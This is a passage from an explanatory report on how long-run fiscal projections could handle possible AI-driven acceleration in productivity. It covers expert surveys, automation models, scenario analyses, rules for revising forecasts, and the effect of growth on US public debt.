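A pension fund needs to know the median and the lower end of the range. If its income rises with productivity and it promises benefits assuming 6.9-fold productivity growth, it would have less than half the expected income in nine out of ten possible futures, and it could not use money from the tenth to cover the shortfall.

A debt forecast needs the debt-to-GDP ratio on each path, because the ratio is not linear in output. If a debt equal to 100% of GDP today keeps the same real value for 75 years, and GDP grows as fast as productivity, the debt falls to 30% of GDP on the slow path and 3% on the fast one. The expected ratio is then 27%. Dividing the debt by mean output gives 14%, which is far too optimistic. The median path is a much better guide to the expected ratio than mean output, because a boom can't reduce the ratio below zero.

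A risk assessment needs to include the unlikely path and its probability, because an average of the likely and unlikely paths matches neither. The mean is useful for comparing policies whose benefits are proportional to output, but a government preparing for mass job losses has to know what would happen to wages and tax revenue if growth reached 5% or more.

### Surveys of growth expectations

The 10% probability above is only an illustration. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed source of actual opinions. It reports a survey, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

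Participants forecast average yearly GDP growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. They first gave an overall forecast, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The instructions stressed that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely firms used it, and that an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. For the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, participants gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

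The table shows the median answers for the five years to 2050, in % a year, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

| Group | GDP, overall view | GDP, rapid AI progress | Output per hour, overall view | Output per hour, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 (0.4–5.0) | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| AI experts | 3.0 (1.2–5.3) | 5.3 (2.3–9.3) | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 (1.0–5.0) | 4.0 (1.0–7.0) | 2.1 | 3.5 |
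| Public | 3.0 (1.0–5.0) | 4.5 (2.5–7.1) | 2.2 | 4.0 |

The economists' median for output per hour is well above the Trustees' 1.63%, and also above the 2.00% that the Trustees assume for businesses. If these economists are right, the official figure is too low as a median as well as a mean. But no group's median comes close to explosive growth of 30% a year, even in the rapid scenario, which economists gave an average probability of 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, reports that some economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had sustained it. Participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

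The median across people doesn't show how high the highest forecasts are, just as the median across futures doesn't show how fast growth could be. A quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of at least 10% for GDP growth to 2050 under rapid progress, and a quarter expected at least 5.5% in their overall view. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions for the rapid scenario, the 90th percentile rose from 7.0% to 8.4%.

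The respondents may not be typical. The team contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Weighting the economists by experience and region changed their growth forecasts only modestly, but it could not correct for any greater interest in AI among respondents. The scenarios have also become outdated quickly. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. By November 2026, METR's time horizon for the best public models was well over a working day, so AI may have reached that level about four years early.

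There is less survey evidence from AI researchers about growth itself. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and others, in which the median forecast of 2,778 researchers was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. But that question was about what AI could do, and people who agree on the date may still disagree about the economic effects. In the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, differences between rapid and slower progress explain only 5% of the variance. The rest is uncertainty about growth within each scenario. Some of this must come from ordinary recessions and booms, which matter a lot over five years.

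### Wider ranges around a constant rate

The simplest way to allow for acceleration is to widen the range of growth rates. The Trustees' alternatives are only 0.3 percentage points above and below 1.63%. CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* examines six changes in economic conditions and two in budget policy. Widening the range requires no theory of AI, and readers can easily compare one year's projections with the next.

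However, a constant rate that matches the final level of an accelerating path overstates productivity in the years before. For example, the hyperbola that starts at 1.63% growth with ε = 0.5 reaches the same level after 75 years as constant growth of 2.5% a year. But by year 40, productivity is 2.7 times its starting level on the constant path, compared with 2.2 times on the hyperbola, so the constant path projects too much government revenue too early. It also understates growth at the end of the period, when growth on the hyperbola has passed 4% a year.

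A wider range of growth rates also usually leaves the projection's other assumptions unchanged. If automation causes the faster growth, interest rates and workers' share of income would probably change too.

### Scenarios with their own income shares

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) changes several assumptions together in each of four scenarios. In three of them, TFP grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster than CBO projects. In one of these three, the extra income goes to everyone in proportion to existing income. In the other two, it goes only to the richest fifth of the population, and one of those two also includes job losses equal to 2% of the workforce. In the fourth scenario, TFP growth is one percentage point higher, 6% of workers lose their jobs, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital.

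The scenarios show which assumptions matter, but choosing the scenarios requires judgement. Dynan and colleagues give no probabilities because they consider assigning them exceedingly difficult, so nobody can calculate a mean from their results. All four scenarios add a constant amount to TFP growth. They differ in how the gains are shared, but growth does not keep rising in any of them. A budget office could add a scenario in which growth keeps rising, the labour share falls and interest rates are higher, and give it a rough probability.

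### GATE, a model of automation

A model can also derive the growth rate from the process of automation instead of assuming it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), for example, first converts spending on chips and research into "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It then calculates what share of work tasks AI can do with that much effective compute, and how many digital workers are available for each task. Finally, it combines human workers, AI and other capital to get total output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

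Users can change the assumptions and see the effect on growth. For example, they can set how much more computing power AI needs to perform all tasks than to perform its first ones. Automation arrives abruptly if this gap is small and takes decades if it is large. Users can also make chip production harder to expand, cap the efficiency of hardware and software, or add a scarce input such as land.

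*GATE* leaves out the effect of AI on research outside AI, which is a serious weakness for this purpose because that effect is one of the main routes to hyperbolic growth. Its documentation explains that including the effect would make growth hyperbolic for many parameter values. Consumption would then become infinite, and the model could not calculate the best level of investment. Because its designers left out the effect to keep the model solvable, its long-run results are poor evidence against hyperbolic growth.

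It also contains no wages or interest rates, because it has no markets to set them. Instead, a single imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximise consumption over time. A budget office could use the model to project output, but not to calculate payroll tax revenue or the cost of government debt. It assumes that displaced workers either all move smoothly into other tasks or all leave work permanently. Korinek and Suh's model, described earlier, does calculate wages, but with a much simpler account of AI development.

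Both models depend on numbers that nobody has measured well, such as the computing power required to automate all work. Their detail can make the forecasts look more reliable than they are. The models are more useful for finding which assumptions produce acceleration than for choosing a central rate.

### Rules for revising the rate

An agency could also keep its constant rate for now and specify in advance what evidence would change it. CBO does something loosely similar when it adjusts its long-run average of TFP growth, and Betz says CBO staff are developing better ways to combine recent policies and other factors with that baseline. But CBO has not published a threshold at which, for example, a rising capital share would lead it to raise its projected long-run growth rate.

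A rule of this kind should revise probabilities and not only the central rate. Suppose an indicator has an 80% chance of giving a signal if growth is about to rise to 5%, and a 20% chance of giving a false alarm otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a signal raises the probability of the fast path from 10% to

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

The mean level of productivity after 75 years rises from 6.9 to 14.3, but the median stays at 3.4. The median would not change until the probability of acceleration passed 50%, and then it would jump to 38.8. An agency that published only the median would therefore appear to ignore the evidence for years and then suddenly make a large revision.

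It is hard to know how often each indicator gives false alarms, because there has been no earlier episode of full automation to test them on, and investment or AI benchmark scores can rise without any acceleration in productivity. News of rapid AI progress would not settle whether growth will accelerate either, since the economists in the survey were more uncertain about growth under rapid progress than they were overall. A rule based on both AI use and productivity would be safer than one based on AI progress alone, but it would react later. Regular surveys could supply the probabilities. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month.

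An agency could combine these methods by keeping its constant-rate median, publishing at least one accelerating path with consistent wages and interest rates, and updating that path's probability every year. The probability would be rough, but omitting the path amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

### How growth changes public debt

American public debt shows why a forecaster cannot simply put a higher growth rate into an existing projection. CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Using CBO's sensitivity estimates, Dynan and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth a year would make GDP 16% higher after 30 years and lower debt by 39 percentage points, to about 136% of GDP, though debt would still grow faster than the economy. Their calculation assumes that everyone's income rises in proportion.

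A short equation shows where the reduction comes from:

yearly change in debt ratio ≈ (r − g) × debt ratio + primary deficit

Here r is the interest rate on the debt, g is the growth rate of GDP, and the primary deficit is the government's deficit before interest payments, as a share of GDP. Faster growth lowers the first term only if interest rates rise less than growth does. CBO expects interest rates to rise by about as much as TFP growth does. GDP growth also rises by about half a point in this example, so r − g eventually returns to about where it was.

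Most of the reduction comes from the primary deficit. Of the 39 points, 30 come from spending growing more slowly than GDP, 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP, and 7 from the combined effect of growth and interest rates on existing debt. Spending grows more slowly than GDP partly because Social Security raises existing retirees' pensions in line with prices, even if wages rise faster. New retirees' pensions follow wages, however, so faster growth eventually makes them more expensive. CBO also assumes that spending on many other programmes would not rise as fast as GDP in the first ten years.

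Congress might not let that happen. Dynan and colleagues point out that revenue and most spending outside the largest benefit programmes have shown no long-run trend relative to GDP. If Congress kept all revenue and spending in line with GDP, only about 7 of the 39 points would remain.

Interest rates are a second major uncertainty. If they did not rise at all, the debt would be a further 12% of GDP lower after 30 years. But they could also rise by more than growth. If every extra point of growth raised interest rates by 1.5 points, an extra half point of growth would increase r − g by 0.25 points. On a debt equal to GDP, that would eventually add 0.25% of GDP to the debt every year, and faster growth could make the debt harder to control. CBO (2026) already gives faster productivity growth as one reason it expects interest rates to stay above their average for the past decade.

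The effect on debt also depends on who receives the extra income. If it all goes to the richest fifth of households, Dynan and colleagues estimate that debt falls by 49% of GDP instead of 39%, because that group pays an average of 25.9% of its income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. This estimate applies the group's average tax rate to all the extra income. But the United States generally taxes wages more heavily than capital gains and company profits, so revenue would rise by less if machines replaced workers and the money went to shareholders.

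### Estimates for the next ten years

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), a Brookings working paper, simulates four versions of an AI boom. One raises productivity across the economy, one disrupts the labour market, one mainly improves health, and one combines all three. In the most favourable case, a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity reduces the yearly deficit to about 2% of GDP in 2036, about 5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be.

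More than half of this gain could disappear, which would leave the deficit above 4.5% of GDP. Harris and colleagues identify five causes: longer lives, income shifting from labour to capital, more people needing income support, higher interest rates, and an AI arms race that raises defence spending. Bove (2026) reports in *AI could shave $2.2 trillion off the deficit* that a highly disruptive version of the boom would add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036. Living longer would benefit them greatly, but each would also receive a pension and medical care for longer. Some of the other costs are less certain, such as military spending, which depends on government decisions that a productivity model cannot predict.

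The Budget Lab at Yale reached a similar conclusion using growth forecasts from the survey by Karger and colleagues. Productivity growth in its middle scenario lowers the deficit by 1.63% of GDP by 2035 (Gaudette and Moller 2026, *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*). Accounting for people leaving the workforce and some spending on displaced workers shrinks the reduction to 0.78% of GDP.

The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) estimates that GDP would have to grow by 3.3% a year, instead of the projected 1.8%, to hold debt at 100% of GDP until 2036. That would take TFP growth of about 2.5% a year, while the highest rate over any ten-year period since the war is 1.9%. Economists' median forecast for annual GDP growth from 2025 to 2029 is also 3.3% if AI progresses rapidly, surpassing people at most tasks by 2030. That growth would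 be only just enough to stop the debt ratio from rising, and it would have to last a decade.

Over the periods that debt forecasts cover, a gradual acceleration would help much less than a constant extra 0.5 points of TFP growth. On the hyperbola that starts at 1.63%, productivity after ten years is only 0.7% higher than under constant growth. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that each extra 0.1 points of growth reduces debt in 2036 by 1.6% of GDP, which implies that this gain would lower the debt by about 1% of GDP. After 30 years, productivity would be 7% higher, less than half the gain from the extra 0.5 points. The hyperbola would overtake the faster constant path only after about 53 years, more than two decades after CBO's debt projection ends.
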